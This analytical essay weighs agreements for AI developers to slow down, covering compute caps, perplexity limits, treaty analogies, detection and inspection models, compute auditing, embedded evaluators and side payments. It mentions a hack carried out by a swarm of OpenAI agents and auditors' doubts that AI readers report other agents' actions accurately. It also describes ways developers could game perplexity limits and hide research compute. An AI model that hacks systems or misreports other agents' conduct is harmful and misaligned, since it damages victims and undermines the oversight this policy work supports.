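Another option is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. If it lasted nine months, as the AI Futures Project suggests, the leader would stay about as many months ahead as it is now. If the agreement instead barred models above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research, the leaders would reach that level first and the others could catch up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge percentage caps to be about as good as these restrictions or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and restrictions on models have more lasting benefits.

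Developers could also limit capability directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Like a common cap on compute, a perplexity limit would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, so a developer that expected to stay ahead would be the most likely to refuse it.

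Even the way developers measure perplexity could favour one of them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 84. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.84 per token, while one that divides it into 120 scores 0.70. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, so only the second model would seem close to the limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this difference.

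Deliberate evasion is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan points out, does not affect this measure. Larsen and colleagues think existing models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers with only this later training. They still support the limit as a first standard that developers could improve.

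### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, five countries agreed to fix their shares of the capital ships they had been racing to build. These were the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals expected to decide a war at sea, and the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large numbers of them after the First World War. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 ships, many of them unfinished, and stop building new ones for ten years.

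The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. Britain had long had the largest navy in the world, but it accepted equality with the United States because the Americans could afford to build a larger one.

Hughes used existing strength as the baseline, and the delegates argued about how to measure it. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them, which put Japan at about 60 per cent of the American level. Japan's naval experts disputed this method and wanted 70 per cent, which they considered the minimum needed to defend the country.

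Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, settled for 60. The navy took up nearly a third of the government's budget, and Katō believed that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. The treaty gave Japan a smaller share than its admirals wanted but probably a larger one than it would have had without a deal. Hughes could hold out for 60 because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

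In return, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap, and the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and most of their other possessions in the western Pacific. An American fleet would have to cross the ocean and fight far from a strong base, so 60 per cent gave Japan more security in its own waters than the ratio suggested.

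The limits on battleships worked well. Between 1923 and 1936, the three largest navies did not start building any. But France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships it would need to hunt them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build.

The navies soon competed to build cruisers up to that size. Japan had finished or started 12 heavy cruisers by 1930. It also designed a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay below the 10,000 tons at which carriers began to count toward the limits.

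A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In London in 1930, they and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality in submarines but only about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly enough that Japan would have about 70 per cent for several years. Many Japanese officers were still furious. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds.

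Japan also developed long-range land-based bombers, partly to make up for the ships it could not build. In December 1941 these bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty in two years. At a final conference in London, it demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies instead of ratios. The United States and Britain refused, Japan walked out in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year. Officers who had always opposed the ratio by then controlled the Japanese navy, and Japan had already seized Manchuria, so a slightly better ratio would probably not have saved the treaty.

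Katō's reasoning nevertheless proved sound. In 1940 the United States voted to expand its navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. The ratio had restrained the United States, the richer country, more than Japan. A developer that expects a rival to outspend it might likewise do better with a permanent 40 per cent share than in a race, but its leaders would have to persuade colleagues who thought the developer deserved half.

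### Missile ceilings

Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War missile treaties. The first agreement to cap long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 2,360 and the United States with about 1,710. The Americans could accept having fewer because they had more bombers and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, and the agreement limited neither. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

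Congress disliked the lower American limit and asked that future treaties not allow the United States less than the Soviet Union. In 1979 the two countries signed a treaty that set a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers instead of a freeze, though the Senate never ratified it. Japan had earlier demanded a common ceiling but did not get one.

A developer's closest equivalent to the ability to retaliate would be enough compute to keep its customers and copy the leader's methods. That might be enough while people direct AI research, but a developer that fell behind after AI took over the research might never catch up.

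Breaches are also easier to hide. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A small breach also matters more under a speed limit than under a cap on missiles. A country that secretly built 20 extra missiles would barely have changed the balance, but a developer that secretly automated its research could pull further ahead every month.

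New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, close to the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed each side. A fixed ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic would be similarly hard to maintain if Google or a Chinese developer grew quickly without being bound by it.

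### Algorithms as the uncovered ships

If developers limited only their compute, they could still compete through better algorithms, as navies competed through cruisers. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic froze their capacity at 1.9 and 1.4 gigawatts, and within a year OpenAI doubled the efficiency of its algorithms while Anthropic tripled its own. Their capacity would then be equivalent to 3.8 and 4.2 gigawatts at the original efficiency. OpenAI would still have 58 per cent of the two companies' hardware but only about 48 per cent of their effective compute, and neither company would have broken the agreement.

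Like the extra warheads, and unlike the cruisers, better algorithms make each unit that the agreement counts more powerful. They are also harder to limit than either, because inspectors can count ships, while a better training method may be a few lines of code.

If an agreement limits finished models but leaves research free, developers can build up improvements they are not allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could quickly return to nearly the original trend if the limit is relaxed or the company breaks it. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Limits on how developers use their compute create a similar danger, because a company can switch its chips back to research. The switch might take only days. By contrast, after the naval limits expired, Japan needed about four years to build its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, which gave its rivals time to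 respond.

Limiting research compute would at least slow algorithmic progress. Under the formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, a developer that cut its research compute to a quarter but kept its staff would make software progress at about 54 per cent of its former speed. A freeze on total compute might not slow that progress at all, because developers could move chips from serving customers to research. A limit on research compute is therefore the better choice if inspectors can enforce it.

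The parties would also have to revisit their shares far more often than the naval powers did. Japan's battleship ratio stayed the same for almost 15 years. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would otherwise grow as fast as their spending, a ratio between them would be 7 percentage points out of date after one year.

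## Setting how much verification an agreement needs

A limit on research compute works only if independent inspectors can check how each developer uses its chips, and developers guard that information. How much the inspectors need to see depends partly on r. Developers that mind their rivals' gains have more reason to cheat in secret, so an agreement between them needs faster detection.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

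In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the discount factor had to be at least (1 + 2r)/(2 + r). If A races while B slows down, and B takes L months to notice, the discount factor for the whole lag has to meet that threshold. With a monthly discount factor of d, A therefore keeps the agreement when

d^L ≥ (1 + 2r)/(2 + r).

A monthly discount factor of 0.98 is equivalent to 0.78 a year. A developer would have this factor if it valued next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's and saw a 13 per cent chance that the rivalry would end within the year. With the same valuation of next year's payoff, a monthly factor of 0.95 would imply a 40 per cent chance. The last column of the table uses the earlier assurance game, in which racing alone is worth less to A than a joint slowdown unless A minds B's gains.

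| Weight r | Longest lag, prisoner's dilemma, d = 0.98 | Longest lag, prisoner's dilemma, d = 0.95 | Longest lag, assurance game, d = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 months | 14 months | No limit |
| 0.5 | 11 months | 4.4 months | 54 months |
| 0.8 | 3.7 months | 1.4 months | 12 months |
| 0.9 | 1.7 months | 0.7 months | 5.5 months |

In the prisoner's dilemma with d at 0.98, an annual audit would be frequent enough if the developers did not mind each other's gains, but slightly too slow at an r of 0.5 and much too slow at 0.8. If the other members need another month to confirm a breach and respond, the detection lag has to be a month shorter.

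A developer would be easier to deter if it minded falling behind but took no satisfaction in its rival's losses, which is how many survey respondents seemed to feel about trade. Its longest lag would be 34 months whatever its r. Negotiators can't tell in advance which kind of developer they face, so they would be wise to plan for the shorter lags.

Inspectors rarely find a breach on a fixed date. If they have the same chance p of finding it each month, A keeps the agreement when

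p ≥ (1 + 2r)(1 − d)/[d(1 − r)].

When d is 0.98, p has to be at least 2 per cent when r is 0, 8 per cent when r is 0.5, 27 per cent when r is 0.8 and 57 per cent when r is 0.9. When r is above about 0.94, even an inspection certain to find the breach within a month would not deter A.

Compute grows so fast that a few months can change a developer's share considerably. Suppose four of the five leading developers froze their compute at the December 2025 level while OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute every year. OpenAI's share of the five developers' total would rise from 28 to 31 per cent in one month, 36 per cent in three and 44 per cent in six. If SpaceXAI broke the freeze instead and grew at the same rate, its share would rise from 10 to 14 per cent in three months and 18 per cent in six.

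OpenAI would struggle to hide a breach that large, because it would have to double its data-centre capacity in half a year. Moving existing chips to forbidden research would be easier to hide. A developer that raised capabilities research from 20 to 66 per cent of its compute would be using 3.3 times as much compute for that research. Its software progress would be about 71 per cent faster by the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, so in three months it would gain about two months on a rival that kept the agreement. If AI systems did all the research, progress would be 3.3 times as fast, and the developer would gain about seven months in the same time. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as developers automated their research, even if r stayed the same.

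### What inspection gives away

Developers could shorten the lag by opening their records to each other, but a rival could learn a lot from those records. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the same problem has prevented most arms control. States would save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm, and they could prove their compliance by allowing inspections. They seldom make such agreements because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

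In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state that expected its rival to notice at once would gain nothing by arming in secret. The lag formula gives a similar result, since any r below 1 meets the condition if L is close enough to zero.

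Coe and Vaynman do not include relative concern in their model, but we can add it to the prisoner's dilemma. The agreement is worth 1 a month more than racing to each party. Suppose inspections also pass secrets worth s a month from A to B. A's gain falls to 1 − s and B's rises to 1 + s, so A accepts if

(1 − s) − r(1 + s) > 0, or s < (1 − r)/(1 + r).

| Weight r | Monthly chance of detection needed | Largest monthly loss of secrets that A would accept |
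|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.05 |

When r is 0.8, inspectors have to be 13 times as likely to catch a breach as when r is 0, and they can reveal only a ninth as much. If A and B learned equally valuable secrets from each other, the losses would cancel out. The developer with the best methods would therefore object most strongly to inspections.

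Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest failure. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The same office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding without also learning how Saddam was protected. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, an AI developer that turns inspectors away may be protecting a training method rather than hiding a breach.

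Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that France considered essential for any limit on armies or air forces, because it feared they would reveal how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run. The Admiralty believed Britain could accept the risk of low stocks only while other countries did not know about them. A developer's records could likewise embarrass it by showing investors and rivals that a large training run had failed or that the developer was short of chips.

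The Washington and London naval treaties avoided the problem because they did not need inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor construction. Countries later used satellites to monitor missile silos without inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 agreement on missile launchers possible.

When inspections were unavoidable, negotiators succeeded by limiting what they revealed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. Their 1987 treaty, which banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, gave inspectors continuous access to far fewer places. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether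 each missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Relations between the two countries had also improved by then, so the new inspection methods may not have been the only cause. But the sensor shows how an agreement can satisfy both requirements. Developers would need a similar tool that could check whether a workload was within the limit without revealing how they train their models.

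### Why the use of chips is hard to inspect

Chips used to develop new capabilities can also be used to serve customers or do safety research. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how such overlaps affect arms control by comparing 24 technologies on two measures. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If they use it for many purposes, an inspector will learn about many things besides the weapon.

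| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell military from civilian use | Nuclear fuel production: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments let them in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West Germany worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

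Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell of the table the "dead zone". They expect military AI to fall there, because distinguishing it from civilian AI would require access to its inner workings, which would expose secrets about many other systems. They think efforts to control military AI by international agreement will face insurmountable challenges.

A limit on the amount of compute would be easier to verify than Vaynman and Volpe's forecast suggests. Advanced chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI could estimate the five leading developers' compute without access to their facilities. Those estimates would probably reveal a developer that secretly doubled its capacity, but they are too uncertain to reveal one that exceeded its limit by a tenth.

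A limit on how developers use their compute seems to fall in the dead zone. A chip looks the same whether it is serving customers or running research, and the data centre that holds it may also hold the developer's models, training methods and customer data. But developers in one country have some advantages over rival states, because they can share an auditor and their government can punish a company that lies. Chemical companies also had trade secrets to protect, and in the negotiations that led to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention they pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

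Simple rules are easier to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models. Inspectors would then only have to check whether any research was happening, not judge which research improved capabilities. But safety research on those chips would have to stop too.

### Tracking what a developer does with its compute

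In November 2026, Dean and Larsen worked out how developers could show that they were keeping to a less drastic limit. A developer would begin by logging everything that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the entry would also give the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. For customer use, it would give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation later went into training. The developer would also store the conversation itself unless it had promised the customer not to.

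The developer would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the workloads, using AI systems for some of the sorting and people for the rest. Capabilities research would include experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and any use of AI within the company for these purposes. Dean and Larsen would also count work that improves both safety and capabilities. The developer would separately estimate how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare chips or new equipment not yet switched on.

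Counting mixed research as capabilities research makes it harder to disguise capabilities work as safety work, but it could also discourage useful safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn about both dangers and want accounting standards that are hard to game, are consistent between companies and do not penalise developers for reducing risks. An agreement might balance these aims by counting only part of the compute for mixed projects, though the parties would then have to negotiate the proportion.

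The next step is disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. The developer would publish how it divided its compute, its methods, the rates it used to convert between chip types, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, a California law. As soon as possible, they would move it to somewhere with serious penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial reports. They expect a chief executive liable for the figures would want to check them carefully. Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen's two full example disclosures divide a developer's compute as follows.

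| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the compute that the agreement would limit. During the slowdown, the developer has nearly two and a half times as much customer compute, including the part that feeds into training.

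The random sample will probably include any large misclassified project. Suppose the developer lists capabilities research that uses 2 per cent of its compute under "other research", which uses 11 per cent in total. About 18 per cent of the compute in that category is then misclassified, and there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers such work.

Recognising it could be much harder. If auditors saw through only one such description in 20, they would have a 24 per cent chance of finding the breach in each disclosure and a 42 per cent chance each month. In the prisoner's dilemma with d at 0.98, this would be enough if r were 0.8 but not if it were 0.9. A small breach would bring a smaller gain than racing does in that game, but the other members might be unwilling to end the whole agreement over it.

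Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure could withstand strong pressure to cheat. They believe further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

If the error is 6 per cent of a developer's total compute, how much it matters depends on how strict the limit is. The table uses the same formula for software progress to show what a developer could gain by exceeding its limit by 6 percentage points.

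| Limit on capabilities research | Actual research | Extra research compute | Extra speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 13% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 43% |

Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Developers who want a very strict limit would therefore need better verification than Dean and Larsen expect, or would have to accept that a cheat could gain a substantial advantage. If they expected every member to use the margin for error, they could set the limit 6 points below the level they wanted. No member would then gain on the others by using the margin.

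An accurate log can still be incomplete. Lifland distinguishes between checking that the developer uses the compute auditors can see as it claims, and checking that it has no other compute. He thinks both checks would be needed for almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips, including a waiting period before a developer uses a new model in its own research. Without the second check, auditors would not know whether the developer was running the model somewhere else.

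The developers' own records are not enough to verify an agreement, because the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Auditors would have to compare those records with the records of chip makers and cloud providers, and trace payments to other companies that might do research for a developer.

The detection lag can be longer than the interval between disclosures. Suppose disclosures are fortnightly and a breach begins just after one of them. If the auditor needs four weeks to examine the next disclosure, and the parties take another two weeks to settle the auditor's questions, eight weeks, or about 1.8 months, would pass before the other members could respond. If d is 0.98, that is fast enough at an r of 0.8 but slightly too slow at an r of 0.9. If d is 0.95, it is too slow even at an r of 0.8. Auditors with continuous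 access to the logs could save most of that time.

If the figures were published, a rival that knew a developer's total compute could also work out how much research the developer was doing. Lifland considers verification essential but public disclosure only desirable, so the auditor could instead issue the pass-or-fail reports suggested earlier as a way to limit jealousy. Such reports would also raise fewer legal problems than competitors exchanging detailed data. But the public would then have to trust the auditor and the companies.

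### Embedded evaluators in practice

By the end of 2026, two developers had begun to give independent evaluators access for safety assessments, though not to enforce a limit on compute. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The evaluators will have access similar to that of employees, so that they can watch models during training, follow decisions and question staff.

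Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that the company had started to give a team from METR this kind of access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Coe and Vaynman recommend a third-party monitor for the same reason, since it can see a state's secrets and tell the other side only whether the state has complied.

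Both sides have to trust the monitor. Anthropic says its evaluators should be experts who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But it conceded in September that nobody had settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but a rival would want assurance that Anthropic could not remove findings about a breach. An agreement could let the developer delay or remove technical details, but not a statement that it had exceeded its limit.

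OpenAI has been more cautious. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. OpenAI said the agreements were a first phase and fulfilled the White House accord, but did not mention Altman's pledge. It later released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which Mowshowitz considers an excellent sign. Pachocki proposed a limit on perplexity, so these data could help others judge whether OpenAI was near such a limit.

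METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company could rely on METR's judgement about the other. METR would then hold sensitive information about two direct competitors, which would make it a target for spies and require strict separation between its teams. Six people might also be too few to watch how a company uses more than a million chips.

To detect a breach of a slowdown, evaluators would have to watch what happens inside the company before it releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing only the finished model. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and the test reveals little about the company's procedures. A developer could also break a limit on research without releasing a model. Apollo Research hopes to do more of this work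 itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound whoever does the work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or refute in public reports. Under an agreement to slow down, a developer could claim that capabilities research used no more than 20 per cent of its compute in a given month, which would be easier to test than a general promise to go slowly. The paper warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

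The amount of evidence is a practical difficulty. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the swarm left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them. It also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its limit on text processed per minute, which ended up at ten times the original.

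If every fortnightly disclosure required that much AI reading, the cost would be about $10 million a year per developer. That is tiny compared with what Anthropic spends on compute, so money should not be the obstacle. The reliability of the AI readers is a bigger concern. METR's team could not be sure that its AI was accurately describing what the other agents had done. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors should therefore check some of the evidence by hand, and they should not depend on the developer under investigation for AI systems or the right to use them.

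### Verification between states

The United States and China would face a harder version of the same problem. No court could punish either of them for a false disclosure, and each would worry about military secrets as well as commercial ones. If they are also more troubled by each other's gains than American companies are, they need to detect violations faster but can safely reveal less.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers methods a country can use alone and methods that need the other country's help. A country acting alone can use satellites to find large data centres and see how much heat they give off, recruit informants, and use customs and company records to help trace chips. These methods could support a limit on very large data centres, but they are much less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. Smuggling and foreign rentals make even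 a count of China's chips uncertain.

Inspectors would need a country's cooperation to see how it uses its chips. The chips could have built-in security features that record their work, or inspectors could attach devices that measure the data passing between chips or the power they draw. A country could also give inspectors a sealed record of its workloads. The inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts in a secure facility and compare the results. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the facility could report only whether the results matched.

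None of these tools is ready to verify an agreement at full scale. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors need to know how much variation to expect when nobody is cheating. They also need to account for operations a developer repeats for legitimate reasons, and to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips or the monitoring devices. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could expose a project the devices did not detect, but only if a government could not silence the people who reported it.

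Several imperfect methods can make a strong system if they do not fail together. Suppose six methods each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach in a given month. If they are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). In the prisoner's dilemma, that detection rate would be enough when d is 0.98 and r is 0.8. The real chance would be lower, because a government that controls the sites, the staff and the power supply could interfere with several methods at once.

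Inspections would also have to continue for as long as the slowdown did, because the chips would remain in place. The 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, let the two countries end inspections after a set period, once they had destroyed the banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries unable to agree on limits to a technology could agree on how they use it. Under a ban on using AI for certain cyberattacks, for example, each side would watch for attacks, and inspectors would not need to read anyone's code. Because each side could respond only after the damage was done, this approach would not work for a danger that nobody could survive or reverse.

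Political change may affect how much monitoring countries will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can lead adversaries to sign arms control agreements. Adversaries that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring as a precaution, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, at least in AI, so an agreement between them would probably need the more intrusive methods.

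The scenario in josefely's explainer begins after a warning shot, an incident serious enough to convince both governments of the danger. This would make them more willing to agree, but it would not give them the monitoring devices. If they had not already developed and tested these, they would have to start with limits they could check from outside, such as limits on large data centres, while inspectors learned to check the rest.

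## Designing side payments between rivals

A developer might refuse to sign a slowdown agreement because its rival would gain too much, and even perfect inspections would not solve that problem. The rival might win it over with a side payment, something of value that a party receives for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse.

### How much to pay

Suppose a deal would bring developer A a gain of 6 and developer B a gain of 1, and both have an r of 0.5. B values the deal at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 and refuses. If A pays B an amount t, A keeps 6 − t and B gets 1 + t. B now accepts if

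(1 + t) − 0.5(6 − t) > 0, or t > 1.33,

and A accepts if

(6 − t) − 0.5(1 + t) > 0, or t < 3.67.

Any payment between these amounts makes both willing to sign. A payment of 1.33 covers B's shortfall of 2 because each unit B receives also leaves A a unit poorer, so it is worth 1 + r, or 1.5, to B. A likewise loses 1.5 per unit, because it gives up the unit and B gains it.

| Weight r | Smallest payment B would accept | Largest payment A would make |
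|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 2.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the two gains add up to G, the range of acceptable payments is G(1 − r)/(1 + r) wide. A payment can therefore make any deal with a positive total gain acceptable to both parties, as long as r is below 1. At r = 1, a payment of 2.5 leaves both parties indifferent, and any other amount makes one of them refuse. If A and B have different weights, a deal is possible when the product of their weights is less than 1. A developer that cares only about relative gains can therefore make a deal with one that doesn't.

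Side payments would make it easier to choose a rule for dividing a slowdown. In the earlier example, a common cap on compute would reduce OpenAI's forecast capacity by 7.1 gigawatts and Anthropic's by 2.6. With an r of 0.5 and no payment, OpenAI would sign only if the extra safety were worth at least 11.6 gigawatts to each company. With a payment, the combined safety benefit only has to exceed the combined loss of 9.75 gigawatts, or about 4.9 each. If the safety were worth 8 gigawatts to each, Anthropic would have to pay OpenAI the equivalent of 1.2 to 3.3 gigawatts.

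The companies could then pick whichever rule was easiest to verify and use side payments to make it fair. They would still argue about the amount, because it depends on the same disputed forecasts, and OpenAI would still benefit from exaggerating its plans.

### What to pay with

These calculations assume that a payment does not change what the rivals can do to each other. Cash may violate that assumption because it can buy compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss in one quarter by buying capacity at short notice. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, $5 billion would rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for at least four months.

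If B spends 60 per cent of a payment on compute and A has to match that spending to keep up, every $1 billion A pays B costs A $1.6 billion in total. An agreement that limits compute would prevent this, which makes cash less dangerous, though B could still use the money to hire A's researchers. Requiring B to spend the payment on safety would not help much, since B could move its existing safety budget to something else.

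A could also compensate B with compute. If A has 60 units and B has 40, transferring 5 units cuts A's lead from 20 units to 10. But this is just another way of dividing the compute, so it can't help developers that have already failed to agree on a division. A could avoid this problem by giving B compute that it may use only to serve customers, which would earn B revenue without speeding up its research. Inspectors would have to be able to distinguish serving customers from doing research.

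Giving B access to A's models might cost A little but be worth a lot to B. If every unit of cost to A brings B two units of value, A could win B over at a cost of 0.8 in the first example, compared with 1.33 in cash. But B might train its own models on the outputs and narrow A's lead.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on what the United States could offer other countries, lists several ways to limit that danger. The provider could share models built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or models one to three generations old. It could also monitor or slow access, and revoke it if the recipient broke the agreement. Each restriction makes the payment safer for A but less valuable to B. Companies already sell access to most of their models, so A would have to offer something B could not buy.

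Safety techniques are probably the easiest thing for a jealous developer to give away, because A also benefits if B's models become safer. But for that reason, B may expect to get them without giving anything in return.

### Owning part of a rival

Equity works differently from the other forms of payment because it gives a developer a reason to want its rival to succeed. Suppose A owns a fraction s of B and minds only what B's other shareholders gain. A deal that brings A a direct gain of V and B a gain of W is then worth

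V + sW − r(1 − s)W

to A, so A's weight on B's gain falls from r to r − s(1 + r). With an r of 0.5, a 10 per cent stake lowers the weight to 0.35, and a stake of one third lowers it to zero.

Some AI companies already own large stakes in their competitors. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent. If Google's r towards Anthropic were 0.5, its stake would reduce the effective weight to 0.29. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 per cent by converting the rest of its loans to Anthropic into shares. If Amazon's r were also 0.5, that larger stake would reduce its effective weight to 0.14. Google has less room to raise its stake, which its contract capped at 15 per cent, according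 to a June report in Fortune (2026).

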